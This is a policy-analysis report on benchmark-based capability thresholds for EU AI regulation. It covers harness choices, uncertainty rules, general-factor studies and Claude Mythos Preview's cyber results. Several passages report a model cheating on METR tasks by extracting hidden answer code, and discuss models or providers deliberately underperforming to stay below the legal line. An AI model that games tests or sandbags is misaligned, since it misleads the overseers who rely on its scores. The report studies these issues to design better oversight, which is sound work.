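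TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator could make the same mistake by taking the reference model's score from one set-up and a new model's score from another.

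OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses these settings in its products, so a test without them may underestimate what customers can do with the model. The company benefits from the higher figure, but its argument is sound for a law concerned with real use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because a shared interface allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, and it now plans to publish both results.

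Under official guidance, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way. They may adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to know what it is capable of, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. An EU authority would want to compare models, because the legal definition does so, and also to find out what each one can do, because that is the reason for regulating them.

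### Scoring a model that cheats

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a fault in it or by breaking its rules. METR (2026) calls this cheating, and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

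| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first is METR's standard method, but METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

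Either treatment would create a problem for a legal trigger. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats often gets a lower score and may escape regulation because it cheated. If cheating counts as success, a model can raise its score by finding faults in the test, although that ability is arguably relevant to cyberattacks. Evaluators can apply either rule consistently only if they detect the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

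METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. An authority bound to a single score could not use such evidence, so it would need a rule, written before the test, for repairing faulty tasks and repeating them.

### What the proposed protocol leaves open

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could supply its test instructions as a ready-made implementation in Inspect, an open-source testing framework. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, their protocol specifies that the model must:

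- reason step by step before answering
- receive no worked examples
- use a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how random its word choices are
- complete the prescribed number of runs

These instructions don't set a token limit, although running out of tokens spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result. They also don't set a level of reasoning effort, so a provider could follow every listed step and still choose an effort level that lowers the score.

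The protocol for agent tests is much looser. It requires tools for running commands and Python programs, and an editor for making precise changes to code. Hobbhahn and colleagues want a set-up that every developer can reasonably provide and that does not badly understate what models can do. The regulator would update it as agent software improves. The protocol leaves open the number of attempts, the budget, the handling of memory and the treatment of cheating, and the last two made most of the difference in the ARC-AGI-3 and METR results. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover agent tests and refers evaluators to other documents.

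Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a trigger needs only relative differences between models, so the agent software, or harness, does not have to be the best possible. This works if a mediocre harness holds every model back to a similar degree, but the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it may not. The model did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort on the Standard harness, but slightly worse with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness. If changing the harness can reverse the order of two settings of the same model, it could plausibly reverse the order of two companies' models as well.

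### Who bears the doubt

A rule for uncertain scores must specify how to treat a model whose margin of error includes the threshold. The authority can compare the threshold with the score itself (the point estimate) or with one end of the margin. It can also require further testing of such models. The table applies each rule to the 33 models, with the threshold fixed at GPT-4o's score of 0.993 and a margin of ±0.25, roughly two standard errors.

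| Rule | The law covers a model if | Models covered | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Its score reaches the line | 9 | Provider and public about equally |
| Lower bound | Its score minus 0.25 reaches the line | 7 | The public |
| Upper bound | Its score plus 0.25 reaches the line | 11 | The provider |
| Band | Its lower bound reaches the line, or further tests confirm it | 7, with 4 more to test | Depends on who pays and which duties apply meanwhile |

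Using the point estimate is the simplest rule, but a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold then has about an even chance of being classified either way. Using the lower bound makes it less likely that a provider takes on duties because of a chance high score. But it also exempts GPT-4o, the reference model, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes capabilities matching the most advanced models. Using the upper bound keeps GPT-4o in the class and adds Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, whose providers would take on duties that a more precise test might show to be unnecessary.

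METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A law with a 120-minute threshold would cover the model if it used the point estimate or the upper bound, but not if it used the lower bound.

The choice of rule also affects how carefully providers test. Suppose a model scores 1.15 with a standard error of 0.126. Under a lower-bound rule it is exempt, because its lower bound, two standard errors below the score, is 0.90. If more thorough testing gave the same score but cut the standard error to 0.07, the lower bound would rise to 1.01 and the model would fall into the class. Providers therefore gain from imprecise tests under a lower-bound rule and from precise tests under an upper-bound rule, where a narrower margin may exempt the model.

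Whatever the rule, the number of runs has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the provider of a model near the threshold could repeat the test until one run scored below it. The authority should require the provider to report every run.

A band limits the effect of a single unlucky result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes training compute as most useful as a first filter. The band still has edges, and Amazon's Nova Pro falls 0.004 below the lower one. But a model that just reaches that edge only faces another test, which is much less serious for its provider than the full set of duties.

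The further test should provide a different kind of evidence, such as a direct examination of dangerous capabilities, because the authority would learn more from that than from repeating the first test. For Mistral Large's gap of 0.051 to equal two standard errors, GPQA-diamond would need about 4,000 questions instead of 198, even if the other benchmarks were free of error. Writing and checking thousands of such difficult questions would be slow and expensive. The authority would also have to decide which duties apply during the wait, perhaps only light ones such as incident reporting.

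### The incentive to score low

Companies usually compete for high benchmark scores, but a legal threshold gives some of them a reason to want low ones. Businesses respond to similar thresholds in employment law. A French firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed staff information to the labour ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp fall at 50. The United States has no such bulge.

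The duties don't have to be very expensive to produce this effect. Garicano and colleagues estimate that they cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm compares its profit at 49 employees with its profit at its preferred size after paying for the duties. A firm that would otherwise grow to 52 loses little by stopping at 49, while one that would grow to 500 loses too much, so the firms that avoid the duties cluster just below the threshold.

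By the same logic, the provider of a model slightly above a capability line has the strongest reason to lower the model's score, and the provider of a record-setting model has very little. A French firm that stops at 49 employees really is smaller, and an AI company might likewise release a weaker model, which would at least reduce the capability that worries legislators. But the company might instead lower the measured score while leaving the model's usefulness to customers almost unchanged. The public would then face the same risk without the protection of the law.

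Regulators would also struggle to see the pattern. The French bulge stands out because there are thousands of firms. With a few dozen models near the frontier, a cluster just below the threshold could easily be a coincidence.

### Countermeasures

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways of deliberately producing a low score. In strategic underperformance, the developer makes the model less competent, either across all benchmarks or on a particular one. In strategic under-elicitation, the model keeps its abilities, but the provider tests it in a way that does not bring them out.

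Their ban on training on the test questions addresses the first. They rely mainly on the detailed protocol to address the second, but concede that it works less well for agent tests. They also propose replacing the provider's result with the authority's if the authority gets substantially better performance "with the same methods" the provider claims to have used.

This last rule needs a definition of "substantially". Suppose the provider and the authority each average three runs on the same 198 questions. In Miller's example, variation in the model's answers alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 2.4 points, so the authority could not confidently rule out chance for a difference of less than about five points. Five points on GPQA-diamond change the score by 0.16, three times the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. A check on one benchmark would therefore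 catch large understatements but miss the small ones that matter near the threshold. The authority should compare the results on all the benchmarks together, because a consistent shortfall is less likely to be due to chance.

The condition about methods is another weakness. If a provider openly uses a poor but permitted set-up for an agent test, an authority using the same methods would get the same poor result. The rule would be stronger if the authority could use any set-up available to ordinary customers, provided that it tested the reference model equally well.

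Independent testing removes the provider's control over the set-up. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret questions are less useful if the model underperforms on a whole subject or behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about its test environment, but did not report that the model was hiding its abilities.

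Testers also need more access than ordinary customers have. For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual safeguards. OpenAI did so voluntarily and had to approve the published account. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change its own conclusions, but cautions that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An authority that relied on such tests would need a legal right to get this access and publish the results.

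### Whether reputation deters low scores

The proposal's remaining defence is commercial. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that customers judge quality by these benchmarks, so a low score would make a provider's model look poor. OpenAI's response to ARC-AGI-3 supports this argument. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the company investigated the harness, ran its own tests and published a higher score within weeks of the model's release. No legal duty depended on the result, so reputation and commercial interest were presumably enough to motivate the company.

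The same episode also exposes a weakness in the argument. OpenAI could repair its model's reputation by publishing a second score, obtained under different conditions, while the official one stood. A provider under a capability trigger could likewise use a low score on the regulator's harness for legal purposes and advertise a high score on its own harness to customers. Both scores could be accurate. If the authority kept its results confidential, customers would see only the higher one.

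Concern for reputation is also least likely to deter deliberate underperformance near the threshold, where the incentive to score low is strongest. Customers are unlikely to notice a loss of two percentage points on each of the four benchmarks. Under the proposal's formula, that loss would lower a score by 0.20, enough to take Qwen2.5 72B from 1.11 to 0.91 and out of the class. A falling score damages a company's reputation gradually, but the company's duties end as soon as the score drops below the threshold. French firms face a similar choice, and many stay at 49 employees to avoid further duties, even though growth would normally bring them more business.

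Epoch AI compared published GPQA-diamond scores for leading models from eight developers with its own test results and found no significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These companies had a reason to exaggerate, so the results suggest that they did not inflate their scores, but do not show whether they would understate them if they had a reason to. With standard errors of two to three points, the comparison would also have missed a small understatement.

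The argument is strongest for companies that compete to have the best model, since they need impressive results and are usually far above the threshold. It is weaker for a provider that competes on price or whose customers run their own tests. An authority could make better use of reputation by requiring providers to submit every benchmark result they publish, along with the test conditions. If a company advertised a much higher score than it had reported, the authority could repeat the test under the advertised conditions for both that model and the reference model. The company would then have to give up either the higher advertised score or the benefit of the lower reported score.

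## What one number hides

A capability score leaves out whatever the benchmarks do not have in common. For the 33-model table, the formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues keeps only the first principal component, which accounts for 69% of the variation between models. The second accounts for 18%, and the third and fourth for about 6% each. Two models with almost the same score can therefore have quite different strengths, and a regulator who sees only the score can't see those differences.

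### Close scores, different profiles

Three pairs of models from the table show how much test results can differ. Each row gives the first model's result minus the second's on each of the four tests, in percentage points.

| Pair | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large and GPT-4o | −3.8 | −2.0 | +8.0 | −3.6 | −0.051 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B | −3.8 | +8.5 | −7.5 | −1.8 | −0.030 |
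| Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro | +2.6 | −20.2 | +17.1 | +9.2 | −0.017 |

The formula gives the two models in the last pair the closest scores, but their profiles differ the most. Claude 3 Haiku scores 17 points higher than the other model in mathematics and 20 points lower in science.

But some of the discarded variation is probably error. A model's discarded variation is the sum of its squared standardised results minus its squared score. For Llama 2 7B, that is 13.54 − 3.07, or about 10.5. Four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1) account for about 59% of the total across all 33, and all four have results that look like a failed test run or an estimated value. The score may therefore hide less about properly tested models than the 69% suggests.

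### The case for one general ability

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that a single component typically explains 40–60% of the variation in human test results. For AI models the figure is usually higher. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73.

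The proposal's formula is based on work by Ruan and colleagues from the same period. If one general ability drives most test results, a regulator loses little by measuring only that ability, and the choice of tests matters less.

However, a strong correlation doesn't show what causes it. Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their finding as general achievement, closer to acquired knowledge than to an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping text from the internet, and that developers improve them with known benchmarks in mind. Either could make results rise together without a shared underlying ability.

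Kearns (2026) offers another explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Using results from a leaderboard of open models, he argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Regulators want a capability trigger partly to avoid the faults of training compute, which also grows with model size. A score that mostly tracked size would repeat some of those faults.

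### The case for several abilities

Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

These studies used factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Principal component analysis mixes the two. With either method, the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, the Kaiser rule, keeps every factor that explains more variation than a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor from random data of the same shape. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used the Kaiser rule with a second criterion, which partly explains its high count. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or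 Many?*, concludes that the number of factors depends on the rule as much as on the data.

The results of factor analysis also depend on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a project on measuring AI abilities, argues that the method requires a set of tests covering most relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need different tests. An analyst who starts with twelve written exams can't discover an ability that none of them requires. The proposal acknowledges that the factors can also become unstable because the populations of models and benchmarks keep changing.

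### What the 2026 studies find

Most recent work on current models favours one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

Zhu used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, in which 96 model configurations had results on all 12 tests. Four of the tests imitate paid work, such as office tasks and customer service at a bank. The first component explained 79% of the variation in results, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

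| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | – | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 1 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | – | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |

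Krakauer also divided the models by release date and found signs that the first component had weakened. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains just four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. With four models, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the results are random. Three of the four tests were also close to saturation by then, which leaves little variation except noise. Zhu's larger and newer sample shows no such weakening.

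Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its results from the other eleven. For the four work tests, a plain average of the other results explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically reliable for the methods that predicted best, and it disappeared with another family of methods that predicted less well. One number therefore comes close to the best available prediction, but both approaches leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

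#### The effect of release dates

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time, since newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that sparse data over a long period exaggerates the correlations between tests. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect cut that factor's share, by a slightly different measure, from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of the drop is very uncertain.

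The 33-model table shows a hint of the same effect. MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 correlate at 0.59 across all the models, but at 0.41 among the nine that score at or above GPT-4o. Nine models are too few to prove much. Still, disputes over a legal threshold will mostly involve models of similar ability, for which the general factor explains less.

#### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for structure in the data behind Epoch's own index. The first component explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all from Anthropic,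 and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the five that scored lowest.

The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on models that program and act as agents. These models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and results rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI regards its second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

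The two explanations look the same to a regulator until a developer does something unusual. If the contingent explanation is right, a general score works as long as the leading companies keep improving every ability at once, but it could fail for a company that focused on one dangerous ability and neglected the rest.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of organisations on 7 April 2026, is the clearest recent example of an uneven advance. Anthropic considered the model so capable at cyberattacks that it launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million, to help secure critical software first.

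The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, tracks their time horizons on cyber tasks at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends.

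Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take experts at least eight hours, even though AISI limited the computing it could use. A newer version also completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at the first, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and three of ten at the second, which no model had solved before.

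The tests included only six long tasks, and the model succeeded on all of them, so the results can't show where it would start to fail. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new trend or an isolated jump. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems.

#### What the general index showed

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looked ordinary that same spring. The record rose by 3.9 points, from 158.6 on 5 March to 162.5 on 9 June. It would have risen by 3.7 points at Epoch AI's estimated trend of 14 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview set none of the records in that period.

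The contrast is less sharp in Anthropic's own figures. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also runs an internal version of the index. According to an online overview of the card, scores on this version had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the analyst places the start of the change. A general score can therefore reflect part of such an advance, but the result depends on which tests and models go into it.

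Combining only cyber tests gave a clearer signal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied a modified version of the index's method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

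A general average dilutes a jump in a single capability. Suppose a suite has 12 tests, one of them on cyberattacks, and a model gains 30 points on that test alone. Its average rises by only 2.5 points, the same as if it had gained 2.5 points on every test. None of the six benchmarks in the EU proposal tests cyberattacks directly, so a jump in that capability would affect the score only through related skills such as programming.

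#### Whether a legal line would have helped

A general threshold would have covered Claude Mythos Preview anyway. Under the one-year rule, the threshold on the day the model was released was 144.6, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had already scored almost 150, and Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.5's successor.

But the threshold would not have alerted anyone to the change. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would have had the same legal status, although only Mythos Preview led Anthropic to restrict access and warn software companies. Above a single threshold, further advances do not change a model's classification. An authority would have learned about the new cyber abilities from AISI's tests, from Anthropic or from the risk assessment that the provider must carry out.

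#### What a cyber score hides in turn

Even a score for one domain combines different abilities. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness in an attack. Most benchmarks in its cyber index measure exploit development, where Epoch AI considers the advance to be large.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on a similar budget. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Claude Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

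A single cyber score would not show whether a model had improved at finding weaknesses in software or at developing exploits for them, and the difference affects what a government should do. If models mainly get better at finding weaknesses, defenders can use them to search their own software before attackers do. A jump in exploit development makes it more urgent to install security fixes quickly, because less time passes between the discovery of a weakness and an attack.

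### Specialist models

A specialised model presents the opposite problem, because its general score may be too low to trigger regulation. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain".

A hypothetical programming model that gets 97% on HumanEval, 40% on MMLU-Pro and 30% on each of the other two tests would score −0.62 under the proposal's equation, far below GPT-4o's 0.99. Raising its HumanEval result to 100% would add only 0.06. The tiered procedure would exempt the model at the first step because its MMLU-Pro result is below 65%.

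Fewer leading models are specialised than their names suggest. Epoch AI gives Cursor's Tab, a code-completion model, and OpenAI's Codex series as examples of specialised models, but adds that general-purpose models dominate the field. GPT-5.3 Codex held the record on the general index for a month in early 2026. Large developers usually train programming models from strong general models, and the resulting models remain strong at other tasks.

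A biology model trained only on genetic sequences could not read an exam question, so it would have no results to enter into the formula, even if it were very useful for designing a pathogen. Changing the formula would not solve this, because the EU's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and a model that can only analyse sequences would probably fall outside them.

The harder case for a capability trigger is a general-purpose model trained further in one field. Suppose a company takes a model just below the threshold and gives it more training in virology. Its virology results could improve greatly while its results in mathematics and programming stay the same or get slightly worse. The overall score might not rise, and the provider would then have no new duties even though the model had become more dangerous.

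### How well general scores predict dangerous abilities

General progress often brings dangerous abilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards stronger cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. If that is right, a score that includes programming and agent tests should at least identify which models need a cyber test.

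Epoch AI measured how closely individual benchmarks follow its index. The correlations ran from 0.46 for the weakest benchmark to 0.96 for the strongest, and the median was 0.90. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because each benchmark is also an input to the index. They also come from ordinary benchmarks, and a test of dangerous abilities could have a correlation anywhere in that range or below it.

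Even if general scores have a correlation of 0.90 with results on a dangerous task, using them to identify the most dangerous models leaves many errors near the top. Suppose both sets of results follow a bell curve, and an authority selects the top 10% of models by general score. The table shows how many of the top 10% on the dangerous task the authority would catch.

| Correlation between the general score and the dangerous task | Share of the most dangerous 10% that the authority catches |
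|---|---|
| 0.90 | 69% |
| 0.46 | 30% |
| 0 | 10% |

At the median correlation, the authority would miss almost a third of the models it most wanted to find. It could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more harmless models too. These percentages are only a guide, because the real distribution of models is not a neat bell curve.

The correlation also complicates claims that a model is safe. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and Ren and colleagues used it as the title of a 2024 paper. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the paper as an audit of the gap between AI safety claims and the evidence for them. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a more capable model will look safer on it, even though the same ability makes the model more useful to an attacker. An authority that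 added such a benchmark to its suite would be counting general capability twice.

Other harms depend less on what a model can do than on how it treats people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue, citing earlier studies, that models with similar capability scores can behave differently towards their users. They tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested in 53% of evaluations. An AI model marked the conversations, and experts agreed with it in 83% of the cases they reviewed. All ten models are highly capable, so a high capability score evidently does not guarantee careful behaviour.

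### Missing a model and misjudging its risks

A single score can be too low for a model that is dangerous in one respect, like the one trained further on virology, or it can be high without showing which dangers the model presents. These two failures call for different remedies.

The first failure is more serious for a trigger because the law would not require an exempt provider to test the model for biological risks, so the error might go undiscovered until someone misused the model. An authority can reduce this risk by lowering the threshold or by using its power to designate individual models, but designation works only if the authority already has some other reason to suspect the model.

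The second failure affects every model in the class, but its consequences depend on what the law requires once a model reaches the threshold. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a covered model to assess its risks, which should reveal whether the model needs protection against misuse in cyberattacks, biology or something else. The score then only has to select models for examination. It would be a poor basis for a law that required a fixed list of safeguards for every high-scoring model.

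Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was much better than its predecessors at developing exploits, but according to the overview of its system card, it did not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The model lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning that such work requires. A rule that prescribed the same safeguards for every high-scoring model could have imposed unnecessary restrictions on biologists while doing too little about cyberattacks.

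### Ability profiles

Researchers have tried to keep more of this information without listing hundreds of test results. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its test results, which are also subject to measurement error. This approach removes the dominant factor that he attributes to size. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

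Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) go further by describing tasks and models on the same scales. According to a summary on The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, their method uses 18 rubrics, each a written scale for one kind of demand a task can make. An automated process rates every task on all 18 to produce its demand profile. The researchers then work out a model's ability profile by comparing these demands with the model's successes and failures. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks.

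An invented example with two scales, knowledge and reasoning, shows how a profile of abilities can predict more than a single score. Model A can handle tasks up to level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and model B has the reverse profile. A benchmark contains five tasks that demand knowledge at level 4 and reasoning at level 1, and five that demand knowledge at level 1 and reasoning at level 4. Each model solves five of the ten, so both score 50%. A new task demands knowledge at level 4 and very little reasoning. The profiles predict that A will succeed and B will fail, but their equal benchmark scores give both the same chance.

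Zhou and colleagues report that their profiles predict success on individual tasks better than strong statistical alternatives, especially when the tasks come from new benchmarks. The demand profiles also show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. If a reasoning test also requires a lot of specialist knowledge, a low score may reflect missing knowledge. The researchers say their scales explain conflicting claims about whether AI models can reason.

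The 18 scales are attractive to a regulator because they can describe harms as well as models. Analysts could rate the steps of a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure on the scales, then check which models had the necessary abilities. This would reveal a specialized model even if its average score was low. The regulator would still need a rule for turning 18 numbers into a decision, and it would have to defend the automated ratings if a company challenged them.

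Fifteen models are also a small basis for a legal standard, and scales of intellectual demand may not describe everything that an attack requires. AISI's simulated attacks require planning and carrying out many steps, and the results depend on how much computing the tester allows. Performance was probably still improving with budget at 100 million tokens, the most AISI tried and 40 times the limit in its shorter tasks. A profile measured on a small budget could therefore understate what a well-funded attacker would get from the same model.

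## Triggers built from several numbers

A law can use several measurements without merging them into one score, but it then needs a rule for which results trigger it. It might cover models that meet every condition, at least one, or a set number, or it might apply the conditions in stages. Besides capability, the conditions can concern a model's behaviour, its number of users or the size of the company behind it.

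### Every test or any test

Suppose the authority sets the threshold for each benchmark at GPT-4o's score: 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval. Of the 33 models in the table from Hobbhahn and colleagues, five reach all four thresholds and 16 reach at least one.

| Lines a model must reach | Models covered | Models added by this rule | Chance of covering a model exactly as capable as GPT-4o |
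|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 6% |
| At least three | 7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 31% |
| At least two | 11 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o mini, Nova Pro | 69% |
| At least one | 16 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | 94% |

The last column assumes that random errors on the four tests are independent. A model exactly as capable as GPT-4o then has an even chance of reaching each line, so its chance of reaching all four is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. With a single score, its chance would be about 50%.

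The every-test rule exempts some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on three tests, including a mathematics test by 18.6 points, but it is exempt because it solved about three fewer of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. A provider could also avoid the rule by deliberately lowering its model's score on one test.

The any-test rule has the opposite fault. It covers Claude 3 Opus because of one extra correct answer on GPQA-diamond, and Llama 3 8B because of a tenth of a percentage point in mathematics. It covers Llama 2 7B because the table lists its MATH-level-5 score as 73.3%, the third-highest result, which is implausible for a model that scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing should score about 10%. The proposal's formula gives this model −1.75 because its other results outweigh the suspicious one. Under an any-test rule, the other results can't offset it, so the authority should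 repeat any test that would bring a model into the class by itself.

In return, the rule would catch specialists such as the hypothetical programming model with 97% on HumanEval and a low overall score, which the proposal's formula exempts. The table contains no such specialist, since the five models that reach the HumanEval line also reach the other three lines.

Each additional test can only enlarge the class under an any-test rule. HumanEval alone covers five models. Adding MMLU-Pro raises the number to seven, GPQA-diamond to 13 and MATH-level-5 to 16. If a harmless model has a probability q of crossing each line by mistake, and the errors are independent, its chance of crossing at least one of n lines is

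1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, a harmless model's chance of crossing at least one line is 19% with four tests, 46% with 12 and 64% with 20. To keep that chance at 5% with 12 tests, the authority would have to raise each line until a harmless model had only a 0.4% chance of crossing it, and the higher lines would miss more specialists. Tests that give similar results produce fewer false alarms than the formula predicts, but they are also less useful for finding unusual abilities.

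A rule that applies only to models that reach the threshold on every test will miss more dangerous models as tests are added. A dangerous model with a 90% chance of reaching each threshold would reach all of them 66% of the time with four tests, but only 28% of the time with 12.

### Capability and safety results

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a dual trigger that uses both capability tests and safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks test whether a model gives dangerous help or behaves harmfully. He includes them because a highly capable model is not necessarily dangerous, while a model below the frontier may still readily help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren also co-wrote the capability proposal, which is part of the same Joint Research Centre collection.

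The study uses the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. It proposes two tiers of testing:

1. Every general-purpose model takes the capability benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as conversations with simulated users. A model below the capability threshold is normally exempt from further tests if these raise no warning signs.
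2. Models above the threshold take more demanding safety tests for specific risks. So do models intended for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their capability.

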